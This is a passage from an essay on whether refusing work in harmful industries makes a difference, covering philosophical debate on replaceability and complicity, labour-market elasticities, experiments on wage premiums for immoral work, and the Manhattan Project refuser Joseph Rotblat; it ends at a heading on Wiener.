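Thomson also described what he called the effectiveness trap, in which officials kept quiet on one issue to preserve their influence for a more important one, and then did the same on the next. Each silence is defensible on its own, and a person who is no coward and still believes the policy is wrong can go on this way for years, sincerely expecting to use the influence later. An AI researcher who lets one hurried release pass to keep a seat at the next review is in the same position.

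Companies can also employ excellent critics without acting on what they find, as Exxon did with its in-house climate scientists. So the presence of worried employees is weak evidence that they restrain a company. Better evidence would be a particular decision that the company changed because someone objected, even though the change put it at a disadvantage. Insiders are often the only people who know of such decisions, and confidentiality may stop them from giving examples, leaving outsiders unable to tell whether an objector is effective or has learned to go along with the company.

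An employee can guard against the trap by writing down, before starting, what would make them leave, and giving the list to a friend outside the company. Carlsmith's condition about public writing is fairly easy to check, but he gave no comparable test for when Anthropic should drop out of the race. He thought that time might come, and wished he were more confident that the company would act on it. Thomson left the government in 1966 and published his account of the trap two years later.

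## The view that refusers are replaced, and reasons to refuse anyway

Bengio and Carlsmith disagree about whether a worried researcher should work at an AI company, but both assume that the choice matters. A sceptic can reply that if the researcher declines, somebody else will do the job, and the industry will do roughly what it would have done anyway.

### The argument, premise by premise

The replaceability argument has three premises:

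1. If one person turns a job down, the employer will give it to someone else.
2. The replacement will do about the same work.
3. The harm that a person prevents by refusing is the difference between what happens if they refuse and what happens if they accept.

If all three are true, refusing prevents almost no harm. The first two are predictions about a particular job and can be wrong, while the third is a rule for counting a worker's impact. William MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, illustrates the rule with a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If the next candidate would have saved nine, she adds only one. By the same rule, a worker in a harmful job adds only the harm that her replacement would not have done.

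Ignoring the rule leads to bad decisions, even though the rule can look like an evasion. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a hundred miners trapped by rising water. Four people standing on a platform can lift them out. A fifth person could join them or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If all five stay and share the credit equally, each can claim twenty lives, which sounds better than ten. But four rescuers were enough, so the fifth saves no additional miners by staying, and the ten other people die.

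### George and the chemical weapons laboratory

The best-known replaceable refuser is George, whom Bernard Williams invented in "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to work, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes chemical warfare. The older man replies that the research will continue regardless, and that the job will go to a rival who has no such scruples and will probably push the research harder.

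A utilitarian judges an act by how much well-being results from it, so a utilitarian should think that George obviously ought to take the job. Williams thought this left out the important idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. He connected this idea with integrity, which he understood as unity between a person's actions and deepest commitments. George's opposition to chemical weapons is part of who he is, and the utilitarian asks him to set it aside because of what a stranger would do.

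Williams didn't think integrity always outweighs the consequences. In a companion example, a captain will have twenty prisoners killed unless a traveller called Jim shoots one of them. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot, but objected to treating the decision as a simple calculation. He considered George's commitments a strong reason to refuse.

Williams also argued that George's situation was not public enough for his refusal to set an example, and that other chemists had probably made up their minds already. His defence of George therefore doesn't depend on refusal changing anything in the industry.

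Jonathan Glover gave the fullest early reply, in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). He thought that when people put keeping their own hands clean first, others usually suffer for it. He also thought that a person can overrule a moral feeling without losing integrity. Someone may recoil from experiments on animals, then think about the medical benefits and decide that the first reaction was excessive. A lapsed churchgoer may feel guilty about staying in bed on Sunday, and is right to ignore the guilt. Glover suspected that we slide from admiring people who refuse into thinking that they chose correctly. In his view, a man who can't bring himself to shoot has a fine trait, but it has too strong a hold on him. Glover had less sympathy for someone who would let nineteen people die to preserve his own integrity.

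This reply is more convincing about Jim than about George, because Jim can see the prisoners and the guns, while George has only a forecast from a man trying to recruit him, about a rival he hasn't met.

### Harms too small to notice

Glover opens his essay with a scientist like George and separates two excuses that are easy to confuse. One is that my contribution is too small to matter, and the other is that someone else will do the work if I don't.

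Glover used a thought experiment to answer the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. A hundred armed bandits raid a village at lunchtime, and each takes the meal of one of the hundred villagers. The next week the bandits have qualms, until they notice that each plate holds a hundred beans and that nobody can tell the difference one bean makes. So each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers go just as hungry as before, though none of them could notice what any one bandit did. Glover concluded that where harm is a matter of degree, each person should count a fraction of the total instead of zero, so if a hundred acts together cause a noticeable harm, each is responsible for a hundredth of it.

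This principle doesn't answer the excuse about replacement. If another hungry man would have taken the place of any bandit who stayed at home, the villagers would have lost every bean anyway. Parfit later used the example of a cart carrying water to wounded men in a desert to show when a small contribution makes a difference. While the cart has room, each added pint gives every man a little more to drink. Once it is full, adding a pint only makes a pint spill out. Similarly, each worker adds a little harm in an industry that is short of staff, so refusing to work there prevents a little, but refusing prevents none if equally good applicants are waiting for the job.

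Glover did not think that asking "What if everyone did that?" would help with the full cart. A fair version of the question has to include the relevant facts, and little would change if every scientist accepted such a job whenever an equally qualified person would otherwise take it.

Glover thought side effects were a better reply. A scientist who declines a weapons job can look for more useful research, whereas the other applicants may not care whether their work is useful. If she accepts, the disappointed applicants will only complain about the job market, but if she declines on principle, she slightly lowers the standing of weapons work among her colleagues and can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Glover wrote that "acts of moral independence help to create a climate where social pressures are less". He also described spirals, in which the number of people acting affects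 how many others join, much as Granovetter did three years later. But he admitted that it is often impossible to say where a spiral will start.

Glover and Williams disagreed about whether a chemist's example matters at all, but perhaps not about what George should do. Glover accepted that the side effects of refusing might not be enough to justify it for an obscure scientist with a large family and little chance of other work, though the case would be different for someone as famous as Bertrand Russell.

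### Wrongs that people do together

Parfit looked for a reason to refuse that would hold even when one person's act changes nothing. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. It would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong, so Parfit proposed that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if that act harms nobody.

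If a weapons laboratory needs four specialists and employs five, any one of them could leave without stopping the work. But the five together make the weapon, so by Parfit's principle each may be acting wrongly.

It is hard to decide who belongs to the set. Parfit chose the smallest group of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently, which sensibly leaves out bystanders. But in the laboratory any two of the five could have stopped the work by leaving, so there are ten such pairs and no single smallest group. Parfit noticed the same problem in a rescue with one rescuer too many, and said his principle needed a further claim. The principle also fits colleagues better than it fits George and his rival, because the rival hasn't yet done anything.

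Four years later Parfit withdrew the principle. In an unpublished draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what we do together. He now held that, judged by the full facts, the two gunmen act wrongly together but neither acts wrongly on his own. Whether each gunman deserves blame is a separate question, which depends on what he intended and had reason to believe.

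The draft contains a more practical test. If acting alone makes nothing worse, any chance that enough others will do the same is sufficient reason to act, but if it makes things worse, a person has to estimate what the others will do. Refusing alone usually makes things worse, as it would in George's case, where his family would suffer and the keener rival would get the job.

A small chance that refusing will succeed can justify a real sacrifice. In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit observed that a nuclear engineer should not ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. That risk amounts to one expected death. By the same arithmetic, a refusal with a one-in-10,000 chance of stopping a project that would kill 50,000 people saves five lives on average. The calculation also has to include the chance that refusal backfires, which may be as hard to estimate as the chance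 that it succeeds.

### MacAskill's defence of controversial careers

MacAskill used replaceability to argue that working in a harmful industry can be better than refusing to. His character Sophie could earn $150,000 a year and give away $100,000. Suppose her best-paid option is engineering for a petrochemical company. Someone else would take the job if she didn't, so MacAskill reasons that her taking it would add nothing to carbon emissions, while her donations would help people who would otherwise get nothing. Because she cares about the climate, she might emit less than her replacement.

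MacAskill's historical model is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis, deliberately kept them inefficient and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. He answers Williams with the example of Friedrich Engels, who worked for a capitalist firm he hated in order to support Karl Marx. MacAskill thinks Engels showed more integrity by staying than he would have by leaving. Similarly, a climate campaigner who recoils from the petrochemical job may be mistaken about what her commitment requires.

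The argument applies to people who give away most of their pay, not to ordinary employees. It is also in tension with two of MacAskill's other remarks. He grants that a charity that hires well will find its second choice slightly less effective than its first. If oil companies hire well too, Sophie is probably better at producing oil than her replacement would be, and may cause more emissions. He also accepts that controversial jobs often pay a wage premium. Refusers have together imposed that cost on employers, even if an employer still has a queue of applicants.

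A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's ethics blog challenged MacAskill over finance. It quoted a man who claimed to have worked on Wall Street for more than thirty years. He asked how much everyone in mortgage securitisation would have to give to charity to undo the damage they had caused, and answered, "More than they have ever made." MacAskill could reply that this counts the whole industry's harm, when the question is how much one more trader adds. But his case would then depend heavily on the claim that refusers are replaced. If Sophie gives away $100,000 a year and her trading does $200,000 of damage, she does net good only if more than half of that damage would have happened without her.

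Schindler is also a difficult model to follow. Glover had already considered a scientist who takes the weapons job to work as slowly as he can without being fired. He warned that constant deceit is hard to confine to one part of a life, and that self-disgust may wear him down.

### Influence and complicity

These arguments raise the question of influence, which is whether refusal changes the industry, and the question of complicity, which is whether a person may take part in what the industry does. People often answer one as if it settled the other. A chemist can believe without contradiction both that a nerve gas laboratory will meet every deadline without her and that she must not make nerve gas.

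Glover found this attitude in Alexander Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, where Solzhenitsyn said that a lie may come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. Glover rejected it as a general rule because it seemed to rest on the doubtful idea that doing harm is worse than deliberately letting the same harm happen. Yet few people abandon it completely. Although someone is always willing to be a hired killer, MacAskill declines to defend working as one, or as a concentration camp guard, partly because he thinks the moral reasons against these careers go beyond their consequences.

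Evidence about wages or company culture can't refute someone who refuses a job to avoid complicity. Such a person also doesn't need to publicise the decision, and Rasetti didn't publicise his. But if the older chemist was right about the rival, George's refusal lets the weapons research go faster, and George has to accept that consequence. A person might also think refusal does hinder an industry and still accept a job there, because her family needs the money or because the harm is slight.

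### Where the premises can fail

When people refuse jobs, the number left empty depends on how strongly employers and workers respond to pay, which economists can estimate. But even if every job is filled, the replacements may not be equivalent to the people who refused.

The replacement may be less able than the person who refuses. 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that MacAskill co-founded, came to think it had overstated the replaceability argument. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) says that someone who suits a job well is probably not especially replaceable in it. Refusal by the most talented candidates for a harmful job therefore prevents the most harm, provided their talent would go into the harmful part of the work. But a less able replacement makes things worse if the job is to stop a dangerous process from leaking.

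The replacement may also arrive late. Suppose a trained researcher resigns, the laboratory takes four months to hire a successor, and the successor needs three more to become useful. The laboratory loses seven months of one person's work, which is a twelfth of the year's labour for a team of seven but less than a thousandth for a team of 700.

Finally, whoever replaces the refuser leaves a vacancy elsewhere, whoever fills that vacancy leaves another, and the refuser's true effect is the sum of the changes along the chain. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls this the iteration effect. Suppose the job George declines goes to a chemist who was designing cigarettes. The tobacco company hires a graduate who would otherwise have taught in a school, and George takes the teaching post. The weapons laboratory and the school are about as well staffed as before, but the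 tobacco company has a beginner in place of an experienced designer. If the laboratory had instead hired a cancer researcher, George's refusal would have left patients worse off.

Replaceability also weakens the case for staying. If anyone could do a worried employee's job equally well, the good she does there would happen without her too. Her case for staying requires that her replacement be as skilled as she is but less conscientious, as in George's story. Experiments can test whether people who take such jobs care less about harm. 80,000 Hours suggests asking an employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you, but a recruiter has a reason to tell a hesitant candidate whatever will make her accept.

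## Pay and selection: who takes the jobs others refuse

When someone refuses a job, it may stay empty or go to someone else, who may care less about the harm. Labour economists can estimate how often each happens, and a few have measured what sort of person takes the job.

### How many posts stay empty

When enough people refuse jobs in an industry, employers have to raise pay. This attracts some people who would otherwise have worked elsewhere, and it leads employers to cut some posts. Economists measure these two responses with elasticities. The elasticity of demand is the percentage of posts that employers cut when pay rises by 1 per cent, and the elasticity of supply is the percentage by which the number of willing workers grows after the same rise.

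If 50 workers (5 per cent) refuse to go on working in an industry of 1,000, and the elasticity of labour demand is 0.5 and of labour supply is 2, pay rises by about 2 per cent before the gap closes. At that pay, employers cut 10 posts (1 per cent) and about 40 more people (4 per cent) are willing to work. Employment therefore falls by 10, or one job for every five refusals.

For the general formula, call the demand elasticity D and the supply elasticity S, ignoring the minus sign that economists usually put on D. If R per cent of the workforce refuses, pay has to rise by a percentage p such that Dp + Sp = R, so p = R/(D + S). Employment falls by Dp per cent. Dividing that by R gives:

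share of refusals that reduce employment = D / (D + S)

In the example this is 0.5/2.5, or a fifth. The employers also pay 990 people 2 per cent more, so their wage bill rises by about 1 per cent although they have fewer staff.

80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* applies the same reasoning to a person who joins an industry. On average the newcomer adds between zero jobs and one, and half a job if labour supply and demand are equally elastic. A new banker probably adds less than half, because other bankers can easily change careers when pay dips. A new charity worker probably adds more than half, because people who want to work for charities are slow to leave. If a profession fixes its number of training places, as British barristers more or less do, one person's choice makes no difference to the total. But an employer with very unusual requirements may hire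 everyone who meets them and still want more, so nearly every refusal leaves a post empty.

The formula gives the average effect of one person's refusal, even though no employer changes its pay scale because of a single refusal. If 1,000 refusals would close 200 posts, one refusal closes a fifth of a post on average. In practice, it usually closes none and occasionally makes an employer give up on a vacancy.

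Nobody knows the elasticities for most industries. One study of nurses at individual hospitals estimated a supply elasticity between 1.3 and 3.8, and a later one estimated 0.1. With a demand elasticity of 0.5, the formula implies that anywhere from one in nine to five in six refusers would not be replaced. *The Impact of Labour Demand Shocks when Occupational Labour Supplies are Heterogeneous* (2025), which uses records of German workers changing jobs, also estimates that supply elasticities differ by occupation. Claims that refusers are always or never replaced therefore rest on guesses about these elasticities.

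80,000 Hours has pointed out that half of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm, so even a modest share can matter. But the formula counts jobs, not output, and an employer that is short of staff can ask its other workers to work longer hours.

### How refusal changes the mix

Suppose an employer would have hired 100 candidates, 30 of whom worry about the harm its products do. If half of those 30 refuse, that leaves 15 among the remaining 85, so the share who worry falls from 30 per cent to about 18 per cent.

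Replacements can lower the share of concerned workers further. If the employer fills 12 of the 15 vacancies, as the elasticities above would imply, and none of the newcomers is concerned, the share drops to 15 in 97, or about 15 per cent. If the newcomers are concerned in the same proportion as the 85 who stayed, it remains at 18 per cent.

The number of people who leave understates the loss if, as Hirschman expected, those who care most leave first. In Centola's naming game, a minority had to make up about a quarter of the group to change its habits. If a workplace behaved at all like that, a fall in the share of concerned staff from 30 per cent to 18 would take them below that threshold. All of this assumes that the people who refuse are the concerned ones, which economists have only recently tested.

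### A price for doing wrong

Adam Smith observed in 1776 that opera singers and dancers earned exorbitant sums because the public thought their work disreputable. He predicted that if this opinion changed, more people would apply and pay would fall. In *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (2024), Schneider, Brun and Weber turned this idea into a simple model and tested it with Swiss wage data, two laboratory experiments and a survey.

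In the model, a worker accepts a job if

pay − effort − (θ × I) ≥ the value of the worker's next best option

Here I is how immoral people consider the job, and θ (theta) is how much a worker minds doing something immoral. Someone who would do a harmless office job for $50,000 might want $51,000 to do the same job for a cigarette maker if her θ is low, and $90,000 if it is high. The employer raises its offer until it has enough staff, and pays everyone the rate the last recruit demanded. If that rate is $60,000, the worker who would have accepted $51,000 receives $9,000 more than she needed.

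The model therefore predicts a wage premium for immoral work and that the people who mind least will take the jobs. It also implies that refusing raises pay for those who take them. But if the employer can find enough people who don't mind at all, pay stays at $50,000 however strongly everyone else objects.

Schneider and colleagues looked for the premium by asking 177 students to rate how moral or immoral 20 Swiss industries were, then comparing the ratings with wages from the national labour force survey for 2010 to 2016. An industry rated one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) more immoral paid 14.8 per cent more per hour, after allowing for differences in age, education, experience, managerial duties, region and the size and sales of the industry.

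The researchers had picked the industries themselves, so they worried they had unconsciously favoured ones that would confirm their theory. They repeated the exercise with 50 industries chosen by research assistants who didn't know what the study was about. The premium was 7.4 per cent using ratings from a new group of students, and 9.1 per cent using ratings from 303 people who broadly represented German- and French-speaking Switzerland.

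About half the premium remained after the first of these checks. But the industries with bad ratings include lending as well as weapons and tobacco, and finance may pay well for reasons unrelated to morality. Survey data can't rule that out, so the researchers also set up their own labour markets.

### A market for bad advice

The first experiment took place in Zurich in 2017 with 240 participants. Each first rolled a die in private and earned more for reporting a higher number. A false report could cost another participant money and reduce a donation that paid for children's malaria treatment. The researchers classed the 66 people who lied for gain as having low moral concern and the other 174 as having high concern.

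Participants then competed for work in groups of six, over 15 rounds. The job was to advise a client choosing among ten options. Nine earned the client a franc and paid for another child's treatment, while the tenth earned the client nothing and took a treatment away. In some groups the adviser had to recommend a good option, while in the others the adviser had to recommend the bad one, on a form stating that it would save the most children. In each round, participants could stay out or name the pay they wanted, and a computer playing the employers hired whoever asked for the least. Everyone could see photographs of the others, who had worked, and what they had earned.

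Almost everyone wanted the honest job, and moral concern made no difference to who got it. People with low concern asked for the dishonest job 91 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for people with high concern. About a fifth of the high-concern group never asked for it at any wage. Low-concern people were 27 percentage points more likely to be doing the dishonest job in a given round. Pay for honest advice settled near 2.90 francs, and dishonest advice paid 2.58 francs more on average. The gap widened over the rounds, even though the people who stayed out could see others earning the money.

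These refusals also reduced the amount of bad advice. Honest markets settled at six jobs a round, while dishonest ones averaged fewer than four, because the pool was tiny and no outsiders could join it. A participant who stayed out may therefore have been trying to protect the malaria donation. The researchers needed a different market to test whether people would refuse when doing so would not protect anything.

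### Refusing when it prevents nothing

The second experiment, run in 2023, had 354 participants. This time every market had exactly four immoral jobs, and computer-controlled workers took any that people refused, so nobody could reduce the amount of immoral work by turning it down.

In the immoral job, the worker chose a false statement playing down gun deaths among American children, which the researchers later showed to people in the United States. The worker also moved money from a donation to Everytown, which campaigns for gun safety, to the National Rifle Association (NRA), which opposes gun restrictions and which most participants disliked. The normal transfer was 0.6 francs, but a worker could pay 0.2 francs from her own earnings to cut it to 0.4, which the computer workers never did.

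Someone who cared only about the outcome should have wanted the job, because the same work would go ahead if she refused, and a computer, if it took her place, would certainly move the larger sum. She was like George the chemist, except that she knew what the computer would do.

Other groups had a moral job, in which the worker passed on a true statement and moved money from the NRA to Everytown. The worker could pay 0.2 francs to raise the transfer from 0.4 to 0.6 francs. Both jobs offered an equal chance to do good, so someone who cared only about results should have found them equally attractive.

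High-concern participants asked for the moral job 96 per cent of the time but for the immoral one only 79 per cent of the time, while low-concern participants asked for the immoral job 97 per cent of the time. When high-concern participants asked for the immoral job, they wanted 1.98 francs on average, compared with 1.13 for low-concern participants. As a result, low-concern participants were 21.5 percentage points more likely to do immoral work, but the two groups did not differ significantly in their likelihood of doing moral work. Over the last five rounds, immoral work paid 0.95 francs, about 1.6 times as much as moral work. One participant left the room and gave up substantial earnings, knowing that this would not affect the donations.

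People withdrew from the work even though this could not reduce how much of it was done. Schneider and colleagues conclude that they were avoiding personal involvement, which is the concern about complicity that Williams and Solzhenitsyn defended. But participants knew that others would see their photograph beside the job, so the result could reflect conscience, concern for reputation, or both. The high-concern group still asked for the immoral job in about four rounds out of five.

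The second experiment deserves more weight than the first because its hypotheses and analysis plan were registered before the data were collected. Brun, Schneider and Weber (2020) registered the first experiment three years after its sessions. Both experiments used students in Zurich playing for small sums, whereas a career in a weapons company involves far more money and many more reasons to stay.

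### What people did once they had the job

People in the immoral job paid to reduce the harm about 34 per cent of the time, while people in the moral job paid to increase the benefit about 17 per cent of the time. The researchers had expected those in the immoral job to behave worse, because low-concern people were more likely to take it.

Schneider and colleagues offer three explanations, all devised after they saw the result. The immoral job paid better, so its holders could more easily afford a good deed. Allowing for pay reduced the gap from 17 percentage points to 10, which was no longer statistically significant. People who had taken the immoral job may also have wanted to restore their opinion of themselves (moral cleansing), or people in the good job may have felt that they had done their share and could be selfish (moral licensing). The experiment could not test the last two explanations.

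This comparison between two kinds of work does not show that a harmful industry behaves better once its critics have gone, because it does not reveal how the immoral job would have gone if nobody had refused it. Comparing workers by their level of concern is more relevant to that question. Across both jobs, high-concern workers paid for the better outcome 40 per cent of the time and low-concern workers 16 per cent. At those rates, replacing 100 high-concern workers with 100 low-concern ones would mean 24 fewer acts of restraint. That supports the fear of people like Carlsmith that something is lost when worried employees stay away, although the refusers' absence also raised pay, which may have made the remaining workers a little more generous.

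### From the laboratory to real employers

Several days before the first experiment, participants filled in an online questionnaire about where they might like to work. It listed 26 well-known organisations and 20 industries, and these questions came before any mention of morality. A separate group later rated how immoral each one was. Among the organisations, they rated Marlboro and the agrochemical company Monsanto the most immoral and the Red Cross the least.

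Low-concern people were also less willing to work for organisations with bad ratings, but the effect was stronger among high-concern people. On a scale from 0 (not at all willing) to 100 (very willing), high-concern people's fitted willingness was about 13 points lower than the others' for Marlboro and about 8 points higher for the Red Cross. The students were rating hypothetical jobs, so their answers had no consequences for them. But people who worked more often in the dishonest job in the laboratory also said they were more willing to join industries that others thought immoral, so the answers had some relation to behaviour.

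### Executives in tobacco, alcohol and gambling

Executives have more influence over what a company does than its other employees. Novak and Bilinski (2018), in *Social stigma and executive compensation*, studied executives at large and medium-sized American companies from 1992 to 2012. Those in tobacco, alcohol and gambling earned about $279,000 a year more than their counterparts elsewhere, or 24 per cent of the average executive's pay. The premium was about $643,000 in tobacco, $196,000 in gambling and $186,000 in alcohol. These figures are in 1982–84 dollars and would be more than twice as large in 2012 dollars.

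High pay could have many other causes, which Novak and Bilinski tried to rule out. They controlled for company size, growth, profits, risk, the quality of the board, spending on lobbying and a measure of managerial skill. They also found a premium of $247,000 among chief financial officers, whose skills transfer easily between industries. Executives' pay in these industries depended less on shares and options than elsewhere, so the premium did not seem to compensate for riskier pay.

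Novak and Bilinski then looked for cases in which the stigma varied. The premium was larger at tobacco companies with headquarters in states that spent more per person on preventing smoking. They took that spending as a sign of local disapproval, and argued that it had little effect on cigarette sales. After a gunman killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in April 2007, executive pay rose at arms companies relative to other firms, and rose most in a narrower group of firearms businesses. The premium was smaller at companies with a record of charity and community work. Executives' pay also rose when they moved into one of the three industries and fell when they moved out, which makes it hard to attribute the whole premium to special talent.

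None of these tests is decisive alone. The test based on the Virginia Tech shooting compares 2007–09 with 2004–06, and a financial crisis and two American wars in those years could have affected arms companies differently from other companies. The tobacco data consist of only 220 yearly pay records. But the tests have different weaknesses, so it would take several coincidences to produce the same result in all of them.

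The executives' salaries seem to have come with career disadvantages. Chief executives in the three industries held 14 per cent fewer seats on other companies' boards, and tobacco chiefs held 35 per cent fewer. Among executives aged 50 or under who left their company, the odds of finding a new job within five years were 68 per cent lower. If half of ordinary executives found a job in that time, for example, only about a quarter of those from the three industries would.

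Novak and Bilinski take this to mean that other companies shun former tobacco chiefs, but someone who has earned a tobacco chief's salary can also afford to retire. Louis Camilleri of Philip Morris International, one of the chiefs they traced, had retired and sat on the board of Ferrari, so at least one company outside tobacco accepted him.

If stigma explains some of the premium, that part has little to do with conscience. An executive with no moral objection to cigarettes might still want extra pay because he expects fewer invitations to join boards. The norm then affects him through other people's refusal to deal with him. The smaller premium at charitable firms suggests that companies can weaken this norm by spending on their image.

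### Polluting firms and the trouble with recruiting

Workers also appear to accept lower pay from cleaner companies, or to demand higher pay from polluting ones. Schneider and colleagues summarise two relevant studies. Krueger, Metzger and Wu found that companies and sectors with better environmental ratings paid lower wages for the same occupation, after allowing for differences between workers. Hedblom, Hickman and List found that a firm attracted substantially more applicants when it advertised its work as socially oriented.

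The laboratory gun experiment fits the second description better. The moral job paid no less than a neutral one, so people would forgo money to avoid doing wrong but not to do good. Actual careers may differ, because a job at a clean company offers years of satisfaction, while participants in the experiment spent only a few minutes working with Lego bricks.

A concerned engineer may also be able to reduce emissions most at a polluting company. Schneider and colleagues cite Hartzmark and Shue, who found that companies in environmentally friendly industries have much less room to improve than heavily polluting ones. If engineers who care about emissions accept lower pay to work for clean companies, they may be moving away from the companies where emissions could fall most.

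In 2015 two tobacco companies disclosed that their image made recruitment difficult, British American Tobacco in its annual report and Philip Morris International in a filing with the American securities regulator. Companies list risks in such documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a listed risk may be small. Older internal documents are stronger evidence because the companies did not write them for investors. Schneider and colleagues cite a 1998 note at British American Tobacco and a 1999 Philip Morris toolkit as examples of image campaigns aimed at recruits. A company would have little reason to run such a campaign if it could fill its posts just as well without one.

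Former recruiters told CNBC in 2019 that Facebook had similar trouble after news broke that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested its users' data. Neither the recruiters nor the tobacco companies said how many jobs went unfilled.

### What higher pay leaves open

A wage premium for immoral work is good evidence that many people avoid it, because it means employers can't find enough people who don't mind the work and have to pay extra to hire some who do. The lack of a premium is much weaker evidence that few people avoid it, because an industry that needs 500 people can fill its jobs at ordinary pay if 500 don't mind the work, even if a million others would never apply.

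Schneider and colleagues point out that the premium also makes a harmful firm pay for a small part of the harm it causes. But if the firm is rich enough to pay the premium, the refusers mainly raise their replacements' pay.

Pay figures don't measure how those replacements behave. Schneider and colleagues give the example of a weapons manufacturer that might stop selling to a war zone if its managers found such sales repugnant enough. If people who would feel that way have already avoided the industry, the sales are more likely to go ahead. But a manager who took the job for the money might also stop them, to feel better about himself or because he can afford to lose the bonus. The company's payroll would be the same in either case. Neither the Swiss survey nor the American executive data recorded what anyone did at work. The one experiment that recorded behavior gave its workers a single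 choice, worth a fifth of a franc.

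## Weapons research: refusals from the Manhattan Project to Star Wars

Wage data combine thousands of private decisions, so they can't show how refusal affected a particular project. In weapons research, historians know who some of the refusers were and what became of the work they refused, so one can ask in each case whether the work slowed and whether other scientists came to see it differently.

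### Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist who worked under James Chadwick in Liverpool. In 1939 he realised that a uranium bomb might be possible, and he spent months unable to decide whether to work on one. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, recorded in 1989, he consulted his old professor in Poland, who found nothing wrong with the rough calculations. The professor said he wouldn't do such work himself, but left the choice to Rotblat's conscience. Germany's rapid conquest of Poland then convinced Rotblat to work on the bomb, because he reasoned that only the threat of retaliation would stop Hitler from using one. He arrived at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's weapons laboratory, in January 1944.

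This reason for working on the bomb lasted less than a year. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an article he wrote four decades later, Rotblat recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day in the war against Germany, and Rotblat felt he was betraying an ally. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr also warned him of a nuclear arms race after the war. Late in 1944 Rotblat learned that the Germans had given up their bomb project and asked to go home.

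Security officers responded with a file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He showed that the agents had invented much of it, and the chief of intelligence conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland. He sailed on Christmas Eve. He avoided the subject for decades, and told the interviewer that he wrote his article only because an editor pressed him.

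Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos could not follow his example because they didn't know he had refused. In Granovetter's terms, a physicist who was waiting for one other person to refuse would have thought Rotblat was just going home out of worry for his wife. His departure didn't delay the bomb either. Rotblat writes in *The Early Days of Pugwash* (2001) that the project did not slow down even after Germany's defeat.

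His motives may also have been more mixed than his article suggests. In *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, his biographer Brown (2025) calls the circumstances of his departure "far more complicated than the moralistic account" he later gave, though no less noble. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) reports that Rotblat's own papers contradict parts of his story. Chadwick had practical reasons to want him in Liverpool, since Rotblat knew more about cyclotrons, the particle accelerators used in nuclear research, than anyone else in England. Rotblat went on working in nuclear physics there for several years before moving to a London hospital's medical college. These doubts affect how much courage to credit him with, but his departure had no visible influence at the time, whatever his reasons.

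### The colleagues who stayed

Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined out of fear of a German bomb, and he later asked some of them why they hadn't left too. Most often they said they were curious whether the theory was right and wanted to postpone any debate about the bomb until after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that even these people were a minority, and that most scientists on the project were content to let others decide how to use their work.

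Some of those who stayed did object. In June 1945, a committee at the project's Chicago branch, led by the physicist James Franck, sent the Secretary of War a report urging the government not to use the bomb against civilians and calling for international control of nuclear energy. Leo Szilard, a leading committee member, followed it with a petition. The government heeded neither, and in August it bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. So these objectors, who had helped build the bomb, had no more effect on its use than Rotblat had on its construction.

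But the petitioners had formed a group and put their position in writing. After the war, they and others set up organisations that became the Federation of American Scientists, which promoted a plan for international control. The United Nations failed to agree on one. In Britain, Rotblat helped to found the smaller Atomic Scientists' Association and organised the Atom Train, a travelling exhibition about the uses and dangers of nuclear energy. When the British government decided to build its own bomb, the association's vice-presidents, some of whom were close to the government, blocked almost all anti-nuclear statements. The association stopped being useful even though it kept its good connections, much as Thomson's officials did over Vietnam.

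Rotblat's wider influence began with an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. He worked out from the fallout on a Japanese fishing boat that the bomb was far dirtier than officials admitted, and told the philosopher Bertrand Russell. The next year Russell, Albert Einstein, Rotblat and eight others signed a manifesto on the danger of nuclear war. Russell asked Rotblat to chair the press conference because he was the only signatory who had worked on the Manhattan Project. Someone who had refused to join from the start, as Rasetti did in Montreal, could not have filled that role.

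The manifesto led to a meeting in 1957 at Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, where 22 scientists from ten countries, including the Soviet Union, discussed nuclear weapons. The Pugwash conferences gave scientists on both sides a way to talk when their governments would not, and pressed for agreements such as the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Rotblat and the organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The conferences helped make arms control a respectable activity for physicists, though their effect on any treaty is hard to separate from that of ordinary diplomacy. Szilard, who had stayed on the project until the end, also attended the first conference. So Rotblat didn't have to leave Los Alamos early to do his later work, even if leaving made people more inclined to trust him.

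### Wiener's open letter

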